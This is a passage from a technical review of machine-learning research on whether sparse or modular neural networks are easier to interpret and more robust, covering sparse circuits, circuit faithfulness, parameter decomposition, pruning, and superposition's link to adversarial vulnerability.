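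Every module must appear in the training tasks, and the modules must not divide into two groups that never appear together. If module A appears only with B, and C only with D, different sets of modules can fit the training tasks equally well but give different outputs on tasks that combine A and C.

The proof also guarantees recovery of the modules only "up to linear transformation", so a network might learn A + B and A − B instead of A and B. It can still produce A by adding the two and halving the result, so it can handle every new combination. But each of its modules mixes A and B, so removing one would affect both. Generalising to new combinations therefore doesn't require the one-to-one match in step 2 of the argument.

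Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that standard fully connected networks can also succeed. They trained these networks on tasks like those in the earlier study. Each task combined up to three of 16 modules at varying strengths, which allows more than 120,000 tasks. The networks received a description of the task along with the input. With enough training tasks and neurons, their outputs accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs on tasks left out of training, depending on how the task was described.

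The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Transformers needed even fewer, so a network's structure still affected how much data it needed. In a second set of tasks from the earlier study, an agent in a small grid world follows combinations of preferences. Ordinary networks chose the right action 82% to 92% of the time on new combinations.

Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate all the combinations with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules. Memorising each combination would take exponentially more neurons. The proof does not show that gradient descent will find the compact solution.

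These results don't necessarily contradict the exponential data requirement that Qian and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. Redhardt and colleagues count distinct tasks and draw fresh examples of each throughout training, while Qian and colleagues count individual examples. Redhardt and colleagues also combine only three modules at a time in their larger tests, and they check whether the network gets new combinations right, not whether its weights separate into groups. Their networks had no separate label for each combination. Jarvis and colleagues' undivided networks did have such labels, which gave them a shortcut that kept them from relying only on the shared features.

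The ordinary networks needed training data that covered the combinations of modules well. They failed when one module never appeared in training or when the modules were split into two groups that were never combined with each other, and they did noticeably worse when a few modules were rare. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, likewise found in image recognition experiments that the diversity of the data mattered and that adding more data was not enough. The modules underlying real data are usually unknown, so it is hard to check whether a training set covers them. Redhardt and colleagues also cite many studies of larger models in which the performance gap between familiar and new combinations did not close with scale.

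In the ordinary networks that generalised, a linear formula could recover from the hidden activations which modules a task used and how strongly. In networks that failed to generalise, this information was lost in the deeper layers, even when the input included it explicitly. The case for modules would predict this link between generalising and having an orderly internal representation of the parts.

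But such a representation does not have to be insulated, because a formula can also recover both inputs exactly from the mixed network with weights of size 0.71. The argument for robustness depends on what happens to one part when another fails, but the scaling experiments tested only new combinations of intact parts.

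## Whether sparse connections make a network understandable

Step 5 of the argument depends partly on how many links the components have. If every component in a network of 100 exchanges information with every other, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 links, and explaining one component means considering 99 of them. If each component has only three partners, there are 100 × 3 / 2 = 150 links, and explaining one component means considering three.

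Sparse connections make each component easier to understand, but not necessarily the whole system, because influence can pass through several connections in a row. In a network of 100 components with three partners each, a component can reach three others directly and up to twice as many new ones at each further step, for a total of up to 93 of the other 99 within five steps. Someone could therefore describe all 100 components correctly and still be unable to predict what the network will do with a new input.

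A component is understandable if a person can say what it responds to and what effect it has. A system is understandable if a person can combine those descriptions to predict what the whole system will do. This requires each description to stay true whatever the other components are doing. Most research aims for something in between, a circuit that explains one behaviour.

### Training with most weights at zero

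Gao and colleagues tested whether weight sparsity makes circuits simpler. A neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, so the researchers trained networks with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each (OpenAI, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, 2025).

After every training step, the researchers kept only the weights furthest from zero in each table and set the rest to zero. If a table has weights of 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.05 and may keep two, the 0.3 and the 0.05 become zero. Training still computes a gradient for both, so either can return if a later step moves it further from zero than one of the weights that were kept. The network started dense, and the share of weights it could keep fell gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

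The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model must predict whether ".add" or "+=" follows a variable's name. The correct answer depends on whether the variable holds a set or a piece of text.

To find the circuit for a task, they trained a mask, as Csordás and colleagues did, but one that switches off *nodes* instead of weights. A node is a neuron or another place where the network stores, reads or writes a single number. The training penalises wrong answers and every node kept, while nodes outside the circuit stay fixed at their average activation. The circuit must still reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Its size is the number of *edges*, the non-zero weights between its nodes.

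The circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers ablated only a circuit's nodes, performance on the task fell sharply. But a small circuit can still be hard to follow, so they also worked through three circuits by hand.

### How one circuit closes a string

In Python, a piece of text that starts with a double quotation mark must end with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit that chooses the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

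1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks. It is positive for an opening mark of either kind.
2. Another neuron in that layer classifies them. It is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. Much later, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. It therefore looks for an opening mark, ignores the text in between and copies the mark's type to the end.
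4. A positive result raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative result raises that of a single one.

Suppose there are ten tokens, the detector is 1 for the opening mark and 0 for the other nine, and the last token's query is 5. The mark then has an attention score of 5 and the other tokens have 0, so softmax gives the mark e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94%, of the attention. If the classifier is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head copies 0.94 or −0.94.

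This account treats the query as a constant. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the query at one value across all the training text, which raised the loss by 0.000026 per token. Removing the query altogether raised it by 0.000147, so a constant reproduces most, but not all, of the query's effect on the loss.

The four main parts of the circuit (the two neurons, the channel that carries the query and key, and the channel that carries the value) have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The description is therefore a good account of how these parts close strings, but not of everything they might do. Only some of the circuit's nodes had a single clear meaning throughout the training data.

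This circuit has only 41 connections, and Gao and colleagues think that someone could find it by tracing connections, without starting from a task. They are less hopeful about the other two circuits. One tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a piece of text. When the code creates the variable, an attention head copies its name to the token that shows its type. When "current" appears again, a later head uses the name to find that token and copies the type. This is easy to describe, but the seven channels involved have 100 connections to the rest of the network. The six main channels of the bracket-counting circuit have 283, and parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217.

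The team chose these three circuits because they looked simple, yet each took a researcher about a day. OpenAI acknowledges that even in models this small, "large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted".

### What sparsity costs

For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, because those weights can go in more places. However, the gain in interpretability depends on how one measures it. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing every activation in a circuit with one of two values, so that each node was either on or off. If that works, a person has to explain only when a node is on, not how strongly. By this measure, models with *more* non-zero weights tended to do better.

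The largest practical drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits built for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues expect that networks with scattered zeros will never be as efficient as dense ones.

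They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses roughly a thousand times as many parameters for each token.

Leading models are unlikely to be weight-sparse, so Gao and colleagues tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with *bridges* between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. In training, a calculation could start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and the result had to match the dense model's predictions.

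The bridges let the researchers change a node they understood in the sparse model and translate that change to the dense one. They gave the dense model text that began with a double quotation mark, then altered the sparse model's quote classifier as if the mark had been single. The translated change made the dense model much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar change to a node that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These two examples, both from a four-layer model, show that the approach can work, but they are too few to show how often it does.

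### Circuits that are readable but wrong

A circuit can give the right answers without working the way the full network does. *Faithfulness* is how closely a circuit's computation matches the network's, and the search for small circuits does not directly reward it.

Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, although the advantage was smaller and less consistent on one of the three tasks. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Rita left,", the correct next word was "when" for a female name and "is" for a male name. No model would have learned this from stories, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the sensible task of choosing "she" or "he" had about 10 nodes.

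Another experiment used phrases like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him" because it refers to Leo. Drori pruned the model on phrases with one male and one female name. A circuit can get these right either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. The full model was still right 81% of the time on such phrases, so it must have been using the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required accuracy on the original phrases, but many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

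Even when a pruned circuit gave the right answers, its parts sometimes had different roles than in the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended mainly to the person's name. In a pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the words, and the circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were active almost only on names. Someone who studied that circuit would conclude that the head does not need to find the name.

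Drori says that these results are evidence against the pruning method, not against training sparse networks. Drori also changed the original method slightly by setting deleted nodes to zero instead of their average, because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that averages might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. In a stricter test, a node outside the circuit could take any value it has in training, and in their early attempts this test was much harder to pass. Their understanding of the bracket-counting circuit correctly predicted errors in the full network, which is good evidence that at least that circuit is faithful. But nobody has yet shown that the 16-fold difference in size would remain if the pruning method also had to produce faithful circuits.

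Pruning can mislead by removing components that cancel each other out. Suppose component A adds 2 to the right answer's score, B adds 3 and C subtracts 3. The total is 2. If we remove B and C together, it is still 2, so A looks like the whole circuit. But removing only B gives −1, and removing only C gives 5, so both matter.

The proposed remedy is to ablate the supposedly irrelevant components in many combinations. A researcher can choose the combinations at random or use an *adversary*, an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging one. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use both in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They warn that an adversary that is too strong may combine many tiny, accidental effects until even a good circuit fails, and they have no settled rule for how strong it should be.

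A circuit that reproduces a network's output may not be the only one that can. Korznikov and colleagues, whose model has sparse activations, looked for a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 prompts. In 14 cases the circuit kept at least 95% of the probability of the right word. But ablating the circuit lowered that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. In some of the others, much of the probability remained, which suggests that the network had another way to produce the same word.

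Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that comparisons between circuits are fragile too. They trained dense and weight-sparse versions of a transformer to choose the next step in short logical proofs. Circuits from the dense version and from a version with 75% of its weights at zero seemed to share most of their important attention heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low, and sometimes close to chance.

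Sheng and Fu also found some evidence of insulation. Some proofs required a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, and others combined rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". They identified components that a sparse model used for combined proofs but not for single-rule proofs. Ablating these components lowered accuracy on combined proofs but largely preserved it on single-rule proofs.

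### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit describes what a few weights do in one task, but each weight may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters across all of a model's training text.

Researchers set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a small program that returns yes or no for every token. For example, one weight in the Python model matters when the token is "import" or "from".

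To score a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the description said yes. *Recovery* is the share of the damage that this repairs. They also restored it only where the description said no, and called the share repaired the *inverse*. The score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Suppose the model's loss is 2.3400 normally and 2.3404 without the weight. If restoring the weight only on tokens that match the description lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.75. If restoring it only on the other tokens lowers the loss to 2.3403, the inverse is 0.25. The score is 0.75, just enough to pass. A description also fails if it matches more than half of all tokens, because otherwise one that matched every token would achieve full recovery.

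A description might still fit only the passages it was based on, so the researchers tested each description on ten new text samples. They called a weight robustly interpretable only if the average score was reliably high enough.

| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on one new sample | Robustly interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
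| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. Drori's two models have the same architecture and training data, so the gap between them is the best evidence that sparsity itself helps. The gap widens as the test gets stricter. Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions shifted the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

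Even so, 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of weights in sparse models are explainable, but they include the weights that are zero. In a model where 990 of every 1,000 weights are zero, only one or two of the remaining ten have a reliable description. The zeros reduce how much there is to explain, but we learn nothing from them about what the network does.

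The true share may be higher, because the descriptions can refer only to nearby tokens and so would fail for a weight that matters whenever a sentence is about a person. The descriptions also specify only when a weight matters, not what it does, and the study did not test them under distribution shift.

Judging by its activations, one neuron in the Python model detects numbers. Its nine non-zero input weights have different descriptions, some for one-digit numbers and others for two or three digits. "Detects numbers" is a fair summary, but to understand how the neuron does this, a person would have to understand all nine weights and how they combine.

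### Finding sparse components in dense networks

Comparing single weights puts dense networks at a disadvantage, because superposition spreads each computation over many weights. *Parameter decomposition* is meant to find better units than single weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes it as splitting a network's parameters into "a sum of sparsely used vectors in parameter space".

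Suppose a table of weights turns two inputs into two outputs:

(3, 1; 1, 3) = (2, 2; 2, 2) + (1, −1; −1, 1)

Here a semicolon separates the rows. All four weights in the table on the left are non-zero, and none has a separate function. But the first table on the right responds only to the sum of the inputs, and the second only to their difference. If both inputs are 1, the second table outputs zero, so we can remove it without changing the result. If the inputs are 1 and −1, we can remove the first. So although the table on the left is dense, each of these input pairs needs only one of the two tables on the right. Each of those two tables is also rank-1, like the adapters in the experiments on narrow fine-tuning, so it reads one combination of inputs and writes one combination of outputs.

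Many decompositions of a real network add up to the right weights. Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method, VPD, searches for one in which each input needs as few components as possible. It also requires that the components an input doesn't need can be removed, wholly or partly, in any combination. During training, an adversary looks for combinations that break this rule.

This second requirement, a form of insulation under removal, matters for understanding the whole network as well as its components. Suppose one set of components explains the model's answer to one sentence and another set explains its answer to a second. If unneeded components never interfere, the two sets together still give both answers, so a person can build an explanation of the whole network from explanations of its answers to single sentences. If unneeded components can interfere, those explanations might not combine.

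Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 28 million parameters outside the tables that translate between words and activations. The method found about 10,000 components in use, of which an average of 205, or 2%, were needed for each token. Many have recognisable roles. One responds to forms of "to be", and another to words like "and" and "but". When the researchers raised the limit on components, the number in use stayed about the same, which suggests that the method does not simply produce narrower components when it is allowed more of them.

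They also used the method to study how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", which it predicts with a probability of 0.586. They first searched without an adversary for the smallest circuit that predicts the word. This circuit had six components in two clear paths. One path carries the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the other recognises "lost" as a verb that a pronoun might follow. They then repeated the search with an adversary.

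| Search method | Components | Probability of "her" | Probability under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The small circuit is easy to read, predicts "her" more confidently than the full model and even works for "The lady lost". But an adversary made the prediction disappear by altering only components outside the circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six components promote "her" but leave out the parts that suppress other words. They did not try to explain all 150. This result, from a different method and a dense model, supports Drori's concern and suggests that faithful circuits may be much larger than the ones people find easy to understand.

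The decomposition is far from perfect. When the researchers ran the model with only the components each token was supposed to need, it predicted text about as well as the original model had after 8% to 12% of its training. The adversary did limited damage with 20 steps of optimisation, but with 160 or more it could change the output completely. Some of the supposedly unneeded components therefore matter in certain combinations.

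Decomposing a whole model also takes a lot of computation. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce it by explaining only chosen inputs and putting everything else into one large leftover component. On the same four-layer model, they extracted 1,638 components that process CSS, a language for styling web pages, using about 7% of the computation needed to decompose the whole model. By themselves, these components predicted CSS roughly as well as the full model does, but they did badly on other languages.

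Vigouroux and Sharkey studied how a 12-layer model completes two common Python abbreviations, "np" for "numpy" and "pd" for "pandas". By swapping what two pairs of components write, they made the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Its predictions on other text hardly changed. This is a strong test because the method was not trained to make such swaps possible, but memorised abbreviations are an easy case. They also warn that if a network does the same job in two ways, the method may find only one of them.

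In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the weights of already trained dense models sparse. They replace a dense table with the product of two sparse ones, which adds a layer of intermediate units and can save many connections. For example, connecting 100 inputs directly to 100 outputs with equal weights takes 10,000 connections, but connecting them through one intermediate unit takes only 200. The method needed less than 1% as much data as the alternatives that train a replacement, and its circuits usually had fewer connections at the same accuracy. Yan and colleagues applied it to single tables in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and to all the attention and MLP tables of GPT-2 small. They judged circuits mainly by fixing the other units at their averages, so the circuits still need to be tested against random or adversarial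 combinations of values.

VPD has not worked well on larger models so far. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested it on one table of weights from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen-3-8B. They showed a language model four passages where a component was active and one where a different component was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 22% of the time for VPD's components and 57% of the time for components from their own method. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

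Cao and colleagues' method ties each component to a recognisable feature in the model's activations. It learns from the table's output instead of the model's final answer. Removing its components from the Qwen table affected the intended feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random ones. But the method leaves out VPD's requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination, because including it gave mixed or worse results. Its components, though easier to recognise, have therefore not had to pass the test that the six-component explanation of "her" failed.

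## Whether sparse networks hold up better under changed conditions

Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges in simplified form, yet it fails on easy inputs. It averages its signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and the model predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a fixed cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. A simple list with 1 opening bracket in 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.1 and the model leaves out the second closing bracket. If a comment adds a stray opening bracket to a simple list, making 2 in 12 tokens, the average rises to 0.17 and the model closes the list twice.

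Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit. Long lists also caused errors in the dense models they used for comparison. Those models matched the sparse ones in ordinary ability but not in computation, since the sparse models need far more of it. In this case, sparse weights made the fault easier to find but did not prevent it.

### Pruned networks on corrupted images

Most of the evidence about weight sparsity and robustness comes from *pruning*, in which engineers delete weights to make a whole network smaller and able to run with less computation. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) repeatedly pruned and retrained image networks. Such methods can remove 89% of the weights in one standard network without reducing its accuracy on ordinary test images.

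The researchers define a network's *prune potential* as the largest share of its weights it can lose before its performance falls. They found that prune potential was often much lower on noisy or corrupted images. For example, a network might be able to lose 85% of its weights before it gets worse on clear photographs, but only 50% before it gets worse on noisy ones. A pruned network could therefore match the original on the usual test and still be more brittle.

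This comparison held ordinary accuracy fixed. The pruned networks had more training than the unpruned ones because the researchers retrained them fully after every round of pruning, so too little training can't explain their brittleness. Including corrupted images in the retraining restored some of the lost robustness. Liebenwein and colleagues advise engineers not to prune at all if unexpected shifts may occur, and to prune fully only if they can account for every shift during training.

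Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argued that the damage comes from unsuitable pruning methods. They pruned 750 networks, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights, and tested them on small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and weather effects. The results depended on the method:

- **Pruning once after training, or gradually during it,** reduced robustness, especially when few weights were left. This agreed with earlier work.
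- **Rewinding** prunes a trained network, returns the remaining weights or the learning schedule to an earlier point, and trains again. It moderately improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.
- **Pruning without training the weights** starts from random weights and uses the data only to decide which ones to delete. It improved robustness the most, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on clean images.

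Each pruned network started from the same design as the dense network it was compared with and had similar ordinary accuracy. The methods used different amounts of computation.

The choice of method can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because Liebenwein and colleagues also restarted the learning schedule after each round of pruning, one of the two kinds of rewinding that helped in the other study. Diffenderfer and colleagues suggest that the original network must also be large enough to have many spare weights. Their results support this: heavily pruned networks were more robust when the original was larger.

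They also combined several pruned networks, each trained on differently altered images, and used a small module to choose the networks whose training images most resembled the test images. Six networks with 95% of their weights removed contain 30% as many weights as one dense network, so sparsity can make redundancy practical. The best combinations reached 92.75% accuracy on the corrupted photographs, a record at the time. But training on altered images and combining networks both contributed to this result, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

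More recent work supports a small benefit from mild sparsity. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*, studied a training method that periodically removes weak connections and adds new ones elsewhere. The networks are sparse from the start or become sparser as they train. They compared three versions of the method with dense training on nine combinations of data set and network. The sparse networks were more accurate on corrupted data in 26 of the 27 comparisons and tied in the other. The gains were at most about 1.1 percentage points on images and 2.7 on videos.

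The sparse networks had the same designs as the dense ones and needed no more computation. The gains are differences in accuracy on corrupted data, not adjusted for any difference in accuracy on clean data.

These gains are not evidence for insulation, because only 10% to 40% of the weights were zero, and separating even two processes of equal size requires 50%. Wu and colleagues instead found that the sparse networks relied less on fine detail in the images, which noise disturbs most. When the researchers removed fine detail from the test images, the sparse networks kept more of their accuracy. Removing the coarse shapes harmed both kinds of network about equally.

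*Are Sparse Neural Networks Better Hard Sample Learners?* (2024) covers a related case, in which networks are trained on corrupted images. The networks had only 30% of the usual training data. With mild corruption, most sparse networks did about as well as dense ones or worse. With stronger corruption they did better than dense ones, but for some of them the advantage shrank again when the corruption was extreme. Sparsity therefore seems to help most when corruption is strong but not extreme, so that the network still has something to learn but can easily fit the noise instead.

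### Subnetworks that work in new domains

Corruption makes an image harder to read, but a change of domain can also make a previously useful clue misleading. In Colored MNIST, for example, the colour of a handwritten digit helps to predict its label in training, but the relationship is reversed in the test, so a network that relies on colour will do badly even if every image is clear.

In *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*, Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian (2022) trained a mask along with the network to select a subnetwork. One penalty encourages each feature to feed into only a few features in the next layer. Another removes features that few later features use. Because the network is trained on several domains, the researchers expected the remaining features to be useful in all of them.

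They added the mask to both ordinary training and *invariant risk minimisation*, a method for finding predictors that work equally well in every training domain. The table shows accuracy for one of their two network designs.

| Training method | Colored MNIST | Rotated MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.2% | 96.5% |
| Ordinary, with mask | 38.2% | 96.7% |
| Invariant | 67.7% | 97.3% |
| Invariant, with mask | 71.9% | 98.1% |

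The mask helped in every case, but on Colored MNIST it added only 3 or 4 points, while changing the training method added more than 30. The subnetworks are smaller than the originals, and the comparison does not control for computation or accuracy on the training domains. The results also include no measure of variation between runs.

Ashok and colleagues cite earlier work that found that fully trained networks already contain subnetworks that rely less on misleading clues. So a robust subnetwork may exist even when the whole network is not robust. Finding it requires information about which clues are misleading, such as data from several domains, but sparsity does not provide that information. Good results on coloured digits may also not carry over to real data. In Nastl and Hardt's tests, methods designed to find stable relationships did no better than ordinary training.

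### Superposition and adversarial inputs

An adversary can look for the most harmful small change to an input, which is a stricter test than random noise. The results for pruned networks are inconclusive. Liebenwein and colleagues cite two studies in which pruning left adversarial robustness unchanged or improved it, and three in which pruning reduced it.

Research on superposition gives a more specific reason to expect a link. If features share neurons, then a network's reading of feature *j* is

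*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ × overlap(*i*, *j*)

where *a*ⱼ is the true strength of feature *j* and the sum covers all the other features. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature *j* by 0.1 or −0.1. On ordinary inputs, most of them are inactive, so they do little harm. An adversary can change all 100 by just 0.02, each in the direction that raises the reading. The total change is 100 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2, ten times as much as changing feature *j* itself by 0.02.

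*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that a small network became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this work to networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active in the data. When features are active less often, the network stores more of them in the same units. Sparse data here leads to more mixing inside the network, so it is not the same as a sparse network.

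Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it fell at the point where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs, so the pattern of overlap matters as well as the amount. Gorton and Lewis then trained the same kind of network on attacked inputs. This made it more robust and reduced superposition, with about half the average overlap between features seen in ordinary networks.

Experiments on a larger image network could test only whether training against attacks changes the amount of superposition, because nobody knows how to set that amount directly. Sparse autoencoders, which describe activations using a few features from a long list, reconstructed the activations of attack-trained networks more accurately, so these networks probably have less superposition. This evidence is indirect, since something else about the training might make the activations easier to reconstruct.

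*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which the right answer could be calculated after any change to the input. The network had to pass the evidence for several classes through a narrow layer and then decide which class had the most. When this layer had as many units as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. As the researchers added classes without widening the layer, robustness fell steadily.

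The overlaps also predicted which attacks would work. If the network reads classes *j* and *k* along directions **w**ⱼ and **w**ₖ, the most effective small change to the input is proportional to

**W**ᵀ(**w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ)

where **W** is the table of weights leading into the narrow layer. The attacks that a standard search found closely matched this formula. An attack designed for one network fooled another only 5% of the time when the two networks arranged their classes differently, but 98% of the time when the arrangements were nearly the same.

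Stevinson and colleagues then tested image classifiers with narrow layers of different widths. On photographs in ten classes, the correlation between the overlaps and an attack's side effects on other classes was 0.89 when the layer had two units, but only 0.16 when it had ten. However, the comparison did not control for accuracy on ordinary images, which rose from 59% to 89% as the layer widened. A second network with steadier accuracy showed the same trend in overlap. Attacks still succeeded with ten units, and the researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only cause.

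Ordinary weight decay can have a similar effect. In networks without a narrow layer, increasing it reduced the number of dimensions the networks effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay, which is commonly used to improve performance on new data, may therefore make some attacks easier.

This is some of the best evidence that poor insulation can harm robustness, because the pattern of harm matches the overlaps between features. It also links robustness with interpretability. Gorton and Lewis note that networks trained to resist attacks tend to have neurons with clearer meanings, as we would expect if they have less superposition. These networks also tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs, and Gorton and Lewis suggest this is because a network with less superposition has room for fewer features.

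### Features with a single meaning

If superposition causes brittleness, features with a single meaning should be more robust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested this on an image network. In one test, they trained the network so that its features can't be negative, which makes most of them inactive on any given image. In the other, they added a sparse autoencoder to an already trained network.

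Zhang and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the three kinds of features. They replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones and measured accuracy on photographs in 100 classes.

| Features | All labels right | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 56.4% | 34.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| Non-negative | 66.7% | 62.3% | 48.1% |

Learning is possible even with 90% wrong labels, because the right class still gets 10% of the labels and each wrong class gets only about 0.9%. The comparison is fairly well controlled, since the main network had the same design in all three cases and accuracy with correct labels was almost the same, although the sparse autoencoder adds parameters and computation.

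Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on clean images and tested them on noisy ones, which is a distribution shift, unlike training with wrong labels. Both kinds of sparse features gave higher accuracy than ordinary features, and their advantage grew as the noise increased. The researchers suggest, based on their analysis of a toy model, that features with a single meaning are easier to separate, so a classifier is less likely to fit the noise.

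### Sparse features and plain probes

Tests on language models have been less encouraging. These tests use *probes*, small classifiers that predict a property of a text from a model's activations. A plain linear probe can use all the activations, while a sparse probe uses only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. If a few meaningful features capture the property, the sparse probe should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

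Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse probes on 113 tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page. Adding sparse probes to the methods researchers could choose from did not improve average results, even when there was little training data or many labels were wrong. The result for wrong labels differs from Zhang and colleagues', perhaps because answering yes-or-no questions about text is very different from sorting photographs into 100 classes.

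The choice of baseline also matters. When Kantamneni and colleagues let sparse probes use every token of a text, the sparse probes did better on about 20% of tasks than plain probes that used only the last token. When they let the plain probes use every token too, that figure fell to about 9%.

One study tested robustness on eight tasks, for example by translating the test sentences into another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The sparse probes often did worse than plain ones. Both kinds used the same language model, but they were not matched for accuracy under unchanged conditions, where the sparse probes were already slightly weaker.

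One feature seemed to detect mentions of living rooms. On English sentences, its AUC was 0.99, meaning it ranked a sentence with "living room" above one without it 99% of the time. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. "Mentions of living rooms" described the feature's behaviour in English well, but didn't indicate that it would fail in French.

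The researchers also asked a language model to judge which features were irrelevant to a task, and then removed them. This improved performance on shifted data in two of three tasks, but by only 0.02 and 0.05 AUC, much less than the drop the shift had caused. So the main problem was that the relevant features did not carry over to the new data.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. Sparse autoencoders did worse than plain probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that differed from the training data.

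Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments do not test how well sparse autoencoders describe a model, because even a perfect description might not produce a better classifier. In Marks's view, they test whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few meaningful concepts. That idea is very close to the claim that interpretability and robustness go together, so the negative results count against that claim even if sparse autoencoders have other uses. Marks thinks a fairer test of interpretability would let people choose which features to keep or remove. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggests that the autoencoders failed to find the right concepts.

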